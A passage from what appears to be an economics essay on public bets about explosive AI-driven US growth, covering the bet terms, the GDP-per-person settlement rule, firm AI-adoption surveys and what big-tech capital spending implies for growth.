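Moll has also bet on this view. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* cover three separate bets at the same odds:

| Betting on fast growth | Stake | Betting against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | | $240,000 |

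At odds of 4 to 1, as in Barnett's bets, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent. The bettors adjust the amounts for inflation, but an extra dollar would still be worth less to people whose incomes had just jumped. Anyone who cared only about the money should therefore want a better than 20 percent chance before betting on a boom. People also make small public bets to make a point, so the odds are only a rough guide to what each side believes. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* favors Moll's side but considers both sides sincere.

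The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, meaning the highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. The bet settles as soon as a BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, but if the figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the bettors wait for BEA's third estimate. Later revisions don't reopen the bet. Neither side has put money in escrow.

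The peak rule excludes growth that only makes up for a slump. If GDP per person fell 5 percent below its peak and then grew 18 percent in a year, it would be only 12 percent above the old peak, and Moll's side would win. The United States has grown fast enough to pass the test only during the mobilisation for the Second World War.

Anthropic's extreme scenario would narrowly pass the threshold of 15 percent annual growth in GDP per person. Its 15.4 percent GDP growth is a continuous rate, equal to a rise of 16.6 percent over twelve months, so the scenario would fall short only if the population grew by over 1.4 percent that year.

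Moll could win the bet and still be wrong about the next 15 years. If GDP per person grew 12 percent a year from 2028 to 2033, Americans would be almost twice as rich, and Moll would collect $10,000. Moll would also win if the boom began in 2035. MacAskill would win if one year of 15 percent growth were followed by stagnation, although that growth would not be sustained. The bet tests whether there will be a very fast burst of growth soon, and does not test Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent.

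### What the data show so far

US growth in 2026 has been ordinary to good. The third quarter's 4.3 percent rate is little evidence of an AI effect, because single strong quarters are common. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) reports that US output per hour grew 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 but has grown only 1.6 percent a year since. A full return to the earlier rate would add 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

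Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Korinek and colleagues cite US Census Bureau figures showing that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed 6,000 executives and found that about 70 percent of firms used AI, according to a summary in Princeton (2026). The Census count includes many tiny businesses, and the wording of the questions probably matters too.

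The surveyed executives reported that AI had had little effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They used it themselves for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three years. If that means a rise from 1.6 to 3.2 percent, GDP growth would be around 4 percent, close to Moll and Imas's baseline. Managers know their own firms well, but they have no special knowledge of how good AI will be in 2029.

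Today's weak productivity figures are not strong evidence against the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same point in mid-2026, and nearly all of the divergence comes after 2027, so the figures would be expected to be weak today under both the extreme and the modest scenario.

Investment gives a better idea of what firms expect. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and forecasters expect roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. They infer from the spending about 5 percentage points of extra growth to 2030. Even if the economy gained that much every year on top of the usual 2 percent, it would grow by about 7 percent a year.

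A rougher calculation suggests that the firms could recover their money with less. If they spend $760 billion a year, the equipment lasts four years and investors want a 10 percent return, each year's purchases must earn about $240 billion a year after running costs. The four years' worth of equipment in use at any time must therefore earn about $960 billion a year. That is about 3 percent of US GDP, and some of it would come from customers abroad. AI would have to become one of the largest US industries, but it could do so in an economy growing at 3 or 4 percent. Some of the spending may also come from fear of falling behind a rival, which would make it even weaker evidence of the growth that firms expect.
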